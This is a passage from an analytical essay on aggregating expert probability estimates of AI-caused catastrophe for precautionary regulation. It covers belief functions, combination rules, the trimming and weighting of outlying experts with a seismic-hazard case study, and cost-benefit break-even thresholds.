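Lohn gets from a triplet to a probability with the formula p = C/(C + N). Ignorance drops out, so a single probability fits any amount of it. An expert who says 25% could mean at least three things:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | She knows all she needs to, and the rest is chance |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | She has almost no evidence, and a quarter of it points to catastrophe |
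| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | She has some evidence for catastrophe and none against |

In the last case, she uses "probability" to mean what the theory calls belief. A regulator who takes plausibility as her upper endpoint would use 25% under one reading and nearly 100% under the other two.

An expert with probability p and ignorance I has a belief of (1 − I)p and a plausibility of (1 − I)p + I. These are the endpoints of epsilon-contamination with unrestricted alternatives, where p is the reference estimate and I is ε. In Lohn's method, therefore, the upper bound also can't fall below ε. An expert who puts the risk at one in a million but has an ignorance of 0.5 has a plausibility of about 50%. Lohn's method improves on epsilon-contamination by having the expert supply ε, so the regulator doesn't have to invent it.

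The formula for p can also be questioned, because it assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence at hand. One could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 5/12 for the die instead of 1/3. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] reflects so little evidence that its probability depends almost entirely on the convention, and an equal split gives 49.9% instead of 25%.

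### A different reading of the 250-fold gap

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate started from medians of 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn points out that both groups could nevertheless have had the same belief in catastrophe:

| | Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

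On these numbers, the groups agree completely about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. The sceptics think they also have substantial evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks there is little evidence either way. The upper endpoints differ only by a factor of two, and a maxmin regulator would take a precaution that breaks even at a 10% probability of catastrophe whichever group she listened to.

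Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but his reading of the debate suggests the opposite. The concerned group's argument from the fate of less intelligent species suggests a high C, and the sceptics' expectation of slow change suggests a high N. The two groups probably also handled ignorance differently, because they disagreed about long theoretical arguments, but nobody asked them how much they thought they didn't know. The equal-belief reading also makes the 25% very sensitive to small changes. If the concerned group's certainty against catastrophe fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005, their probability would double to 50%.

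### Combining two experts

In Lohn's main worked example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. There is no evidence for catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined belief is 0.32. The plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

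If the remainder is certainty against, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.03 where both point to catastrophe and 0.68 where both point away from it. The other 0.29 (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) is *conflict*, where one points each way. The theory has several rules for dealing with it:

- *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29, so that the total is 1 again. Belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042.
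- *Yager's rule*, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, moves the conflict into ignorance. Belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable. She multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance. These are all the results:

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
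| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

Distrusting the experts raises the plausibility of catastrophe, because the analyst moves weight from their evidence against it to ignorance. An analyst who gave no weight to either expert would get a plausibility of 100%.

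### Where the conflict should go

Dempster's rule makes sense for witnesses. Lohn adds a second witness, who is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, so the jury can rule out that case, which had a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Rescaling the rest gives a belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's, with 12.5% left as ignorance. Yager's rule adds the 0.6 to ignorance instead of rescaling, which gives 20% for Mustard, 15% for Plum and 65% for ignorance.

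Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict strongly. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule gives the tumour a belief of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance. Sentz and Ferson consider this more honest because it doesn't alter the evidence by removing the conflict.

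Yager's rule also has a problem with forecasts, because experts can conflict in the theory's sense even when they agree. Two experts who both say 15%, and claim no ignorance, have a conflict of 0.255. If a hundred experts all say 1%, Yager's rule gives a plausibility of 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A maxmin regulator who used 63% as her upper endpoint would take a precaution that breaks even at 10%, although every expert would reject it.

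### What independence assumes

Both rules multiply the experts' numbers, which is right only if each expert contributes separate evidence. Sentz and Ferson note that neither rule is *idempotent*, meaning that combining an opinion with itself changes it. If ten experts repeat one argument that gives catastrophe 15% support, and the analyst assigns the remaining 85% to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 80% when it should still be 15%.

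Independence also explains how combining estimates of 15% and 20% can produce 4.2%. When no expert claims any ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the odds. This treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so the rule counts each estimate as separate evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started from a shared estimate of 10%, and separate evidence had raised it to 15% for one and 20% for the other, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of 28%. For the panel of five invented experts, Dempster's rule gives about four in 100 trillion, far below the panel's lowest estimate.

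Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers, so the assumption that their evidence is independent is hard to defend. If everything the 15% expert knows is already part of what the 20% expert knows, their combined belief should be 20%, not the 32% that Dempster's rule gives. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling. Applied to his two experts at 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* suggests a generalisation of Dempster's rule for when independence is doubtful. It selects the combination with the least conflict and, where several qualify, the least specific one.

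### Why the range may not bound a probability

For one body of evidence, belief and plausibility can be treated as the ends of a credal set. An expert with the triplet [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] can be read as leaving open every probability from 10% to 40%, and Sentz and Ferson likewise describe belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds. Lohn, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, warns that this reading can fail once an analyst combines conflicting sources.

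Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows the failure with a puzzle about three prisoners. Exactly one will be found guilty, and each is equally likely to be. A jailer who knows the verdict must name an innocent prisoner other than prisoner 1, and he names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is guilty, he had no other choice. If prisoner 1 is guilty, he could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on his habits, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the interval has zero width even though nobody has learned anything about the jailer's habits.

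The rule also gives 1/2 if the jailer names prisoner 3, so prisoner 1's belief that he will be found guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever he hears. If he would try to escape only when that belief was above 40%, he could decide to escape just because the jailer was about to speak. Pearl concludes that rational decisions can't be based directly on belief functions, since a person who used them this way would pay for useless information.

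Lohn's example has the same problem. If the regulator entered 4.2% as her upper endpoint, maxmin would reject a precaution that breaks even at 5%, even though both experts, at 15% and 20%, would take it. The 4.2% is not an upper bound on their probabilities, and it is a good estimate only if their evidence is independent and 50% is the right starting probability.

Pearl objects to belief itself as well as to the rules. He interprets belief as the probability that the available evidence *proves* a claim. Someone repairing a circuit normally wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. The regulator is in the same position, because her expected loss depends on whether the catastrophe happens, however strong the evidence was beforehand.

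Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as a rich language that fits how people summarise observations, but Pearl adds that the available methods of combining evidence can't use this richness. Pearl would convert each expert's answer into a *likelihood ratio*, a factor by which to multiply one's prior odds. For a triplet, his formula gives (C + I)/(N + I). Depending on which of the three readings of "25%" the expert meant, the factor is 1/3, 0.998 or 4/3, which would change a prior of 0.4% to 0.13%, leave it almost the same, or raise it to 0.53%. The reading without ignorance lowers the regulator's estimate even though the expert thinks the risk is 25%, because this method also treats 50% as neutral.

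### The two questions a survey would need

Lohn would keep asking experts for a probability and add two questions:

1. How certain are you that the catastrophe will occur, or how strong is the evidence that it will?
2. How certain are you that it will *not* occur, or how strong is the evidence that it won't?

The answers give C and N, and the remainder is ignorance. Asking experts for the probability as well would show whether they follow Lohn's formula. For an expert who answers 10% for and 30% against, the formula gives 25%, but she could also say 40%, which splits her ignorance equally, or any other figure between 10% and 70%.

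Lohn concedes that the combination rules can give strange and varied results and that none suits every case. He also accepts that the strength of the evidence is no easier to know than the probability, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, so the extra answers could be less accurate. But judging how reliable an expert is may be easier than judging whether she is right, as it can be with witnesses. His main claim is that the extra answers would help people understand and communicate the risk, and this claim is less vulnerable to Pearl's criticism than the rules are.

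For a maxmin regulator, the question about evidence against catastrophe is more useful, because subtracting the answer from 100% gives the expert's plausibility. She can treat each expert's range as a credal set and take the hull of the ranges, without Dempster's or Yager's rule. The upper endpoint might then come from an expert with a low estimate. If the expert at 0.4% is only 60% certain that no catastrophe will happen, that expert's plausibility is 40%, well above the most worried expert's 25%. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and more aggressive policy. Under maxmin, an expert could push the regulator towards an expensive precaution just by admitting that they know little.

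## Excluding or down-weighting outlying experts

If one expert's answer can decide whether the regulator takes an expensive precaution, she may want to leave that answer out or give it less weight. She then needs a rule for choosing which answers to exclude or down-weight. Some rules are based on how far an estimate lies from the others, some on how well the expert does on test questions, and some on how well the expert can defend the estimate.

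### Trimming by rank and by distance

*Trimming* means dropping a fixed share of the estimates at each end. For the five invented experts, trimming 20% at each end removes the estimates of 0.0001% and 25%. Removing only one of them has very different effects depending on which it is:

| Estimates removed | Range of the rest | Maxmin takes the precaution at | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
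|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% to 25% | 1%, 5% and 10% | 5.7% | 0.21% |
| Lowest | 0.1% to 25% | 1%, 5% and 10% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Highest | 0.0001% to 3% | 1% only | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| Both | 0.1% to 3% | 1% only | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Maxmin depends here only on the highest estimate, so a rule that treats both ends alike can make the regulator less cautious but never more cautious. This is true of any panel, because removing estimates never raises the highest one. Averages can move either way. Trimming both ends cuts the average of the probabilities by about four-fifths but more than doubles the average of the log-odds.

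Trimming matters much less when other experts also gave high estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the 95th percentile of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 37%, so a regulator who dropped 5% of the estimates at each end would still take all three precautions. Dropping one Samotsvety forecaster at each end only lowers the top estimate from 40% to 35%. The illustrative panel is sensitive to trimming because nobody on it gave an estimate between 3% and 25%.

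The best argument for trimming is that it protects against deliberate exaggeration. An expert who wants a restriction, and knows that the regulator uses maxmin, can get it by giving a high enough estimate. If the regulator always drops the highest estimate, at least two experts have to exaggerate.

She could instead drop anyone who is more than a certain number of standard deviations from the average. This rule also depends on the scale, and an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In a group of n people, nobody can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average, which is 2 for a panel of five. A cut-off of two would therefore never exclude anyone from such a panel, even someone who answered 99.9%, and a cut-off of three would never exclude anyone from a panel of ten or fewer.

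With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations on the probability scale, she drops the expert at 25%. If she then recalculates and applies the rule again, the expert at 3% is 1.7 standard deviations above the new average, so she drops that expert too. The highest remaining estimate is then 0.4%, and she refuses all three precautions.

### Cooke's classical model

These rules judge experts by their answers to the question in dispute. The *classical model*, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, judges them by their answers to other questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the procedure:

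1. The analyst chooses *seed questions* from the experts' field. She knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. Cooke recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.
2. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
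3. These values create four intervals, and the analyst counts how many true answers fall in each. In the long run, a perfect assessor's shares would be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfect assessor would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck. The analyst calculates the relative entropy of the observed shares from the ideal ones, multiplies it by twice the number of questions, and looks up the result in a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).
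5. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's answers are, compared with a flat distribution over a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers.
6. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and rescales the results into weights that add up to 1. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

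Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the numbers of true answers in her four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Her calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the score is only about 0.002, because far too many true answers fall outside her ranges. Counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 give 0.55, but she could achieve that just by giving enormous ranges, which the information score penalises.

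A strict cut-off on calibration scores excludes most experts. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. They stress that an expert with zero weight is still useful, because her answers help to set the range that the final distribution covers.

Unlike trimming, this method can raise a pooled estimate. Suppose only the experts at 0.1% and 25% pass the cut-off, with equal scores. Their average is 12.6%, more than twice the whole panel's 5.7%. But if the regulator applies maxmin to the convex hull of the passing experts' estimates, exclusion cannot raise the upper endpoint.

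### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Hanea and Nane compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies that used at least ten seed questions. The performance-weighted combination was clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies, about as well calibrated in 41% and worse in 8%. It was also more informative in the vast majority. The comparison favors performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them, but Hanea and Nane say that tests on separate questions gave similar results. They also note that equal weights often do well when the aim is a single best estimate instead of a range.

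The evidence for trimming is weaker. The median, which is the most heavily trimmed average, beat individual forecasts in the 2022 tournament, but that doesn't show it beats a plain average of all the answers.

These results may not apply to an AI catastrophe. In the classical model, experts normally estimate quantities, such as the number of infections in a region, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but researchers have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. *Expert Elicitation* points out that accuracy is hard to measure in the cases that call for expert judgment, because other data don't exist. Hanea and Nane warn that good performance on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In the tournament, people's short-run accuracy was unrelated to their long-run risk estimates.

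Even a rule that improves accuracy on average can lead to bad decisions about rare disasters. Suppose that on each of many panels, four experts say 1% and a fifth says 25%, and that the fifth is right on one panel in twenty while the other four are right on the rest. Dropping the fifth leaves an estimate of 1%, which is right on 95% of panels and has a smaller average squared error than the plain average of 5.8% (0.0029 against 0.0040).

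But the overall chance of disaster is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.2%. If the loss is 1,000 units, a precaution that halves the risk saves 11 units on average, so it is worth buying at a price of 10 units. A regulator who always drops the fifth expert will always refuse it. If such disasters were common, she would eventually learn of the mistake from her losses, but nobody would be left to correct the rule after an extinction.

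### Expert 5 and the earthquake studies

US engineers disagreed about an outlier after two large studies of earthquake hazard in the 1980s. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assessed sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Eleven experts estimated where and how often earthquakes would occur, and five others supplied models of how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. The laboratory then combined every pairing of the two kinds of expert.

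The electricity industry's research institute ran its own study and got much lower averages, though the medians were usually closer. The National Research Council, which reviewed the episode, explains that when numbers span several orders of magnitude, their average depends mostly on the largest ones.

Some of Livermore's high results came from one ground-motion expert, known in the documents as Expert 5. Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) gives results with and without him for a uranium plant in Kentucky. It reports the ground acceleration on rock that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Livermore's median figure was 0.31 g with all five experts and 0.25 g without Expert 5, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. When the analysts gave equal weight to Livermore's results and those of the industry study, the figure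 was 0.22 g with or without him.

His effect on averages was a bigger problem. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) explains how to use the two studies at its own sites. The guidelines' working group decided against using the average curves because they generally lay above the 85th percentile, where the department doubted that the estimates were realistic.

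The group excluded Expert 5 in one draft and restored him in a later one because his "conservative bias" would make engineering assessments more stable until somebody resolved the differences between the studies. A reviewer, whose comments the Department of Energy printed, objected that this raised the design figure by 25–40%. The reviewer added that engineers already include small margins at many steps, which together can double or triple the final demands on a building.

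The final version excluded Expert 5. According to the Department of Energy, engineers using it take the geometric mean of the two studies' median accelerations, then multiply by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest earthquakes, to represent uncertainty. These factors are also matters of judgment, but they are visible, so people can argue about them directly. The working group had another reason to exclude Expert 5 that didn't depend on how extreme his numbers were. The Department of Energy notes that he had since changed his own model, and that preliminary new results for one site were closer to the old results calculated without him.

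Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993 and found that Expert 5 was only part of the problem. The earthquake-frequency experts had originally given the height and slope of a line relating earthquakes' frequency to their magnitude, with a separate uncertainty for each. Combining these uncertainties could imply unrealistically many large earthquakes. In the new interviews, the experts saw the historical data and estimated the frequencies directly at two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower.

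Sobel reports that the new frequency estimates alone reduced the average hazard about fivefold at an acceleration of 0.2 g. New ground-motion estimates reduced it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site, and all the changes together reduced it by a factor of 5 to 30. If Livermore had dropped Expert 5 and changed nothing else, much of the exaggeration would have remained. The public's shift from 2% to 1 in 30 million suggests that the way a survey asks about AI risk can matter at least as much.

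### The 1997 guidance

The dispute led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute to sponsor a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out the committee's procedure for the most complex and disputed questions. The report defines an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who, in the view of the other panel members and the people running the study, cannot support it with solid data or reasoning.

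A small team called the *technical facilitator/integrator* runs the panel and takes responsibility for the result. Before changing anyone's weight, it brings the experts together to share data and challenge one another's models. Each expert then gives two estimates, her own and the one she thinks the whole informed scientific community would give.

The team may reduce an expert's weight if her position is much rarer in the wider expert community than on the panel. Budnitz and colleagues mention a past study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on a 12-point scale could occur throughout the northwestern US. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a weight of 1/5, but they suggest 1/100 if only one seismologist in a hundred would agree with it. The expert must have every opportunity to argue to the panel and outside reviewers that her position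 is representative, and the team must document and defend its final weighting.

Removing an expert from the panel is a separate matter and depends on conduct. The team should discuss the criteria with the panel in advance and needs the panel's support to remove anyone. In a study of Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, experts could be removed for promoting one theory to the exclusion of all others, failing to put in the time, or refusing to work openly and professionally with colleagues.

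Budnitz and colleagues see no need to down-weight an expert whose estimate is unusually *low*, because doing so would hardly change the average. This saves effort, but any correction for outliers then lowers the estimated hazard, much as trimming lowers the upper endpoint under maxmin.

Lowering an expert's weight doesn't change the convex hull unless the regulator treats the lower weight as a cap. If she gives the expert who estimates 25% a weight of at most 1/5 and lets the others have any weight, her upper endpoint is 7.4%, so she takes the precaution that breaks even at 5%. If the cap is 1/100, the endpoint is 3.2% and she refuses the precaution.

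The committee's own test probably wouldn't justify the lower cap. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, nearly half the respondents gave at least 10%, though for a broader event with no deadline. The median among AI safety leaders was 25%. An expert who gives 25% may be the only one on a panel of five to go that high, even if more than one in a hundred experts in the wider field would do so.

The test of data and reasoning is harder to apply to AI than to earthquakes because nobody on either side has solid data on extinction, and the two sides disagree about which reasoning is sound. If the panel's majority judges a dissenter's reasoning, it may simply confirm its own view. Even a fair test of representativeness may exclude or down-weight an expert who noticed something that the other 99 missed.

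### How strong the grounds should be

The regulator could lose much more by wrongly excluding the highest estimate than by wrongly keeping it. The precaution costs 25 units and halves the risk of losing 1,000. If the true risk is 25%, the precaution saves 125 units on average, so she loses a net 100 if she refuses it because she excluded that expert. If the true risk is 3%, it saves only 15, so she loses a net 10 by taking it. If one of these two figures is right, she should exclude the expert who estimates 25% only if she thinks that expert has less than a 1-in-11 chance of being right.

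A regulator who uses credal sets may be unwilling to name such a chance. Still, the unequal losses are a reason to demand stronger grounds for dropping a high estimate than a low one. They also justify checking the high estimates more carefully, since under maxmin those are the ones that can change the decision.

### Tests that do not look at the number

An estimate of 25% on a panel where everyone else says 3% or less could be a mistake, an answer to a different question, or the only informed view. The regulator can't tell which from the number alone, so she needs other tests, and she should apply them to every expert.

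To catch misreadings, she can ask each expert to restate the event, the deadline and the assumed policies. The committee's question about the wider community also helps. An expert who answers 25% and expects most others to say the same may have misunderstood the question. An expert who answers 25% but expects most others to say 1%, and can explain why she thinks they are wrong, has probably understood the question and disagrees with them.

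Coherence checks can find mistakes in both the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose the expert at one in a million also gives a 1% chance that humans lose control of AI and a 1% chance that everyone then dies. Those answers imply a risk of at least one in 10,000. Suppose the expert at 25% says that extinction from AI would require a loss of control, and gives a 40% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that everyone then dies. Those answers imply a risk of only 8%.

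The regulator should show both experts the conflict and let them revise their answers, as Livermore did with its experts. If the second expert settles on 8%, the regulator still takes the precaution that breaks even at 5% but refuses the one that breaks even at 10%. If the regulator had excluded that expert, she would have refused both. But coherence is a weak test, since an expert's answers can be consistent and still badly wrong.

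Requiring a written rationale is a more demanding test. Readers from both sides of the debate could grade the rationales with the probability estimates removed. They would often still guess which side the writer was on, so they should answer narrow questions, such as whether the argument concerns the right event and whether it answers the strongest objection. Serious experts on both sides would probably pass, since both groups in the 2023 debate understood their opponents' arguments well. The regulator may therefore have no good grounds for excluding anyone.

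An analyst should choose the tests for excluding or down-weighting experts before she sees their estimates. The classical model requires experts and analysts to commit to the scoring method in advance, whereas the Department of Energy's working group was still debating how to treat Expert 5 after it knew how much his input raised the results. If she excludes someone, she can publish the decision with and without that person's estimate, as Risk Engineering did for Paducah.

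## The precautionary verdict compared across constructions

A regulator who publishes her decision with and without one disputed expert can also publish the decision she would reach under each way of building the set. The comparison shows which choices in building the set affect whether she takes the precaution, so she can stop arguing about the others.

### The illustrative panel

In the table below, contamination and relative entropy both start from the panel's median of 0.4%. Contamination uses an ε of 5%, and relative entropy uses a radius of 0.05. The last two rows are single pooled probabilities, which she compares with the break-even probability t in the same way.

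| Construction | Upper endpoint | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 25% | Take | Take | Take |
| Hull without the highest expert | 3% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| Contamination, any alternative | 5.4% | Take | Take | Refuse |
| Contamination, alternatives within the hull | 1.6% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| Relative entropy | 3.7% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low confidence level | 0.4% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
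| Medium confidence level | 3% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| High confidence level | 25% | Take | Take | Take |
| Linear pooling | 5.7% | Take | Take | Refuse |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.21% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Two rows give different verdicts only when t lies between their endpoints. Contamination with any alternative and relative entropy lead to different verdicts between 3.7% and 5.4%, so a regulator whose precaution breaks even at 2% or 8% doesn't need to choose between them. Keeping or dropping the highest expert changes the verdict over a much wider range, from 3% to 25%.

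At t = 1%, every set supports the precaution except the one that contains only the median. At t = 5%, contamination and linear pooling both support it, but they exceed the threshold by less than one percentage point, so a slightly smaller ε or a slightly lower estimate from the most worried expert would reverse those verdicts. At t = 10%, only the sets that include the estimate of 25% support the precaution, so the regulator can ignore the technical differences between the other methods and concentrate on whether the expert who gave it is credible.

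The upper endpoint also determines how much she would pay to halve the risk. With a loss of 1,000 units, she would pay up to 500 times that endpoint, which is 125 units for the hull, 15 without the highest expert and about 1 with logarithmic pooling.

### Published estimates

The same comparison works for real answers if each event has its own row. The middle columns below use the same ε and radius as before, with each group's median as the reference estimate.

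| Group and event | Median | Relative entropy | Contamination | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters: extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3.6% | 5.4% | Above 10% |
| Tournament AI experts: same event | 3% | 9.8% | 7.9% | Above 10% |
| All tournament participants: same event | 1% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 13.2% | 9.8% | At least 70% |
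| AI safety leaders, 2026: extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 39% | 29% | 95% |

Only the first three rows concern the same event. Among them, the choice of population changes the medians' verdict at t = 1% but not the hull's verdicts. It doesn't change the verdicts under contamination either, because ε alone puts each endpoint at 5% or more and none of the three endpoints reaches 10%. With relative entropy, she takes the precaution that breaks even at 5% if she consults the AI experts and refuses it if she consults the superforecasters.

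The verdict still depends on the pooling method when everyone in the tournament is included. With the answers of zero left out, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of about 0.4%. The published average is an annual risk of 0.12%. Any set of answers consistent with that figure and with the highest answer has an average between 3.5% and 8.9% for the whole period. The regulator would refuse the cheapest precaution under logarithmic pooling and take it under linear pooling. Linear pooling supports the precaution that breaks even at 5% only if the average for the whole period is above 5%, which the published figures don't establish.

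The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts is the clearest case in which the choice of experts matters more than the choice of construction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports final medians for the same event of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. If the regulator consults only the sceptics, her upper endpoint is 2% with the hull, 2.4% with relative entropy and 5.1% with contamination, so under all three she refuses a precaution that breaks even at 10%. If she consults only the concerned group, she takes that precaution under any set that contains the group's median. The organisers created this gap on purpose, but a regulator who appoints her own advisers could easily create a similar one by accident.

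Selecting people within a group can matter as much as choosing between groups. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' forecasts. For extinction from AI by 2100, the AI experts' median falls from 3% to 0.24%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.088%. A regulator who used only the 0.24% median would refuse the precaution that breaks even at 1%, but that decision would rest on the forecasts of only five people.

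The assumed condition can instead favour precaution. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. The same people's unconditional medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. If we assume AGI will arrive by 2070, the experts' median therefore supports the precaution that breaks even at 5%. Part of the increase may come from the wording, because the conditional question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

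That problem affects the whole bottom row of the table. The safety leaders' median exceeds all three break-even probabilities, but it isn't limited to AI. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of global catastrophic risk this century that each member of its expert panel attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% under rapid AI progress and 30% under slow progress. Applying those shares to the leaders' 25% gives about 17% and 7.5%, so at t = 10% the verdict depends on which share is used. This adjustment is rough, because the panel was considering the death of over a tenth of humanity and the leaders may attribute a larger share to AI than the panel does.

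### What reducing the risk is worth

The break-even probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% are illustrative. Economists have tried to work out more realistic ones, some of which are far lower.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). A precaution that halves the risk is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

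cost per person / $5 million.

By this formula, the "cheap" precaution that breaks even at 1% would cost $50,000 for every American. The one that breaks even at 10% would cost $500,000, or nearly six years of output. A programme that costs 1% of output for ten years comes to about $8,500 per person. If it halved the risk, it would break even at 0.17%. The regulator would then have reason to adopt it under every construction in the first table, including logarithmic pooling, and would not need to settle how to build the set.

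If the programme removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 0.85%, and the programme is not worth its cost under either the median or logarithmic pooling. How well a precaution works may therefore deserve more of the regulator's attention than how the set is constructed. The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

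The $10 million figure describes what people will give up to avoid small risks. It becomes unreliable when the implied payment is several years' income, so Jones builds a model in which each further sacrifice of consumption hurts more. His baseline case has a single 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year.

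This model can show how much maxmin increases spending on a precaution that can vary in size. Jones also considers risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%. Someone who averages over that range acts on 1% and spends 15.8% of output, while someone who treats it as a credal set and uses maxmin acts on 2% and spends 23.2%. Solving his equation for the panel's endpoints gives spending of about 6% for a risk of 0.4%, 27% for 3% and 48% for 25%, although the last risk is well beyond those he studied. Spending varies proportionally much less than the endpoints do, so a bad choice of construction does less harm here than in an all-or-nothing decision.

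Below a risk of about 0.24%, however, optimal spending in the model is zero, and the panel's logarithmic pool is just under that. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2050 were 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts, so the model gives no spending for the superforecasters' median and a great deal for the experts'. The superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 would justify some spending only if one ignored that it covers most of a century, while the model covers the next decade or so.

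### The break-even probability of stopping AI

Stopping AI altogether would sacrifice far more than a safety programme would. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest risk of extinction at which society should still go ahead with AI. This cutoff is the break-even probability for a ban that removes all the risk and all the benefits. In the report's formula, r is 1, L is everything people would have if AI went well, and c is the part of L that depends on AI.

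He assumes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The cutoff then depends mostly on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being. If it is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. The cutoff also depends on whether AI helps people live longer:

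| γ | No effect on health | Life expectancy up ten years | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
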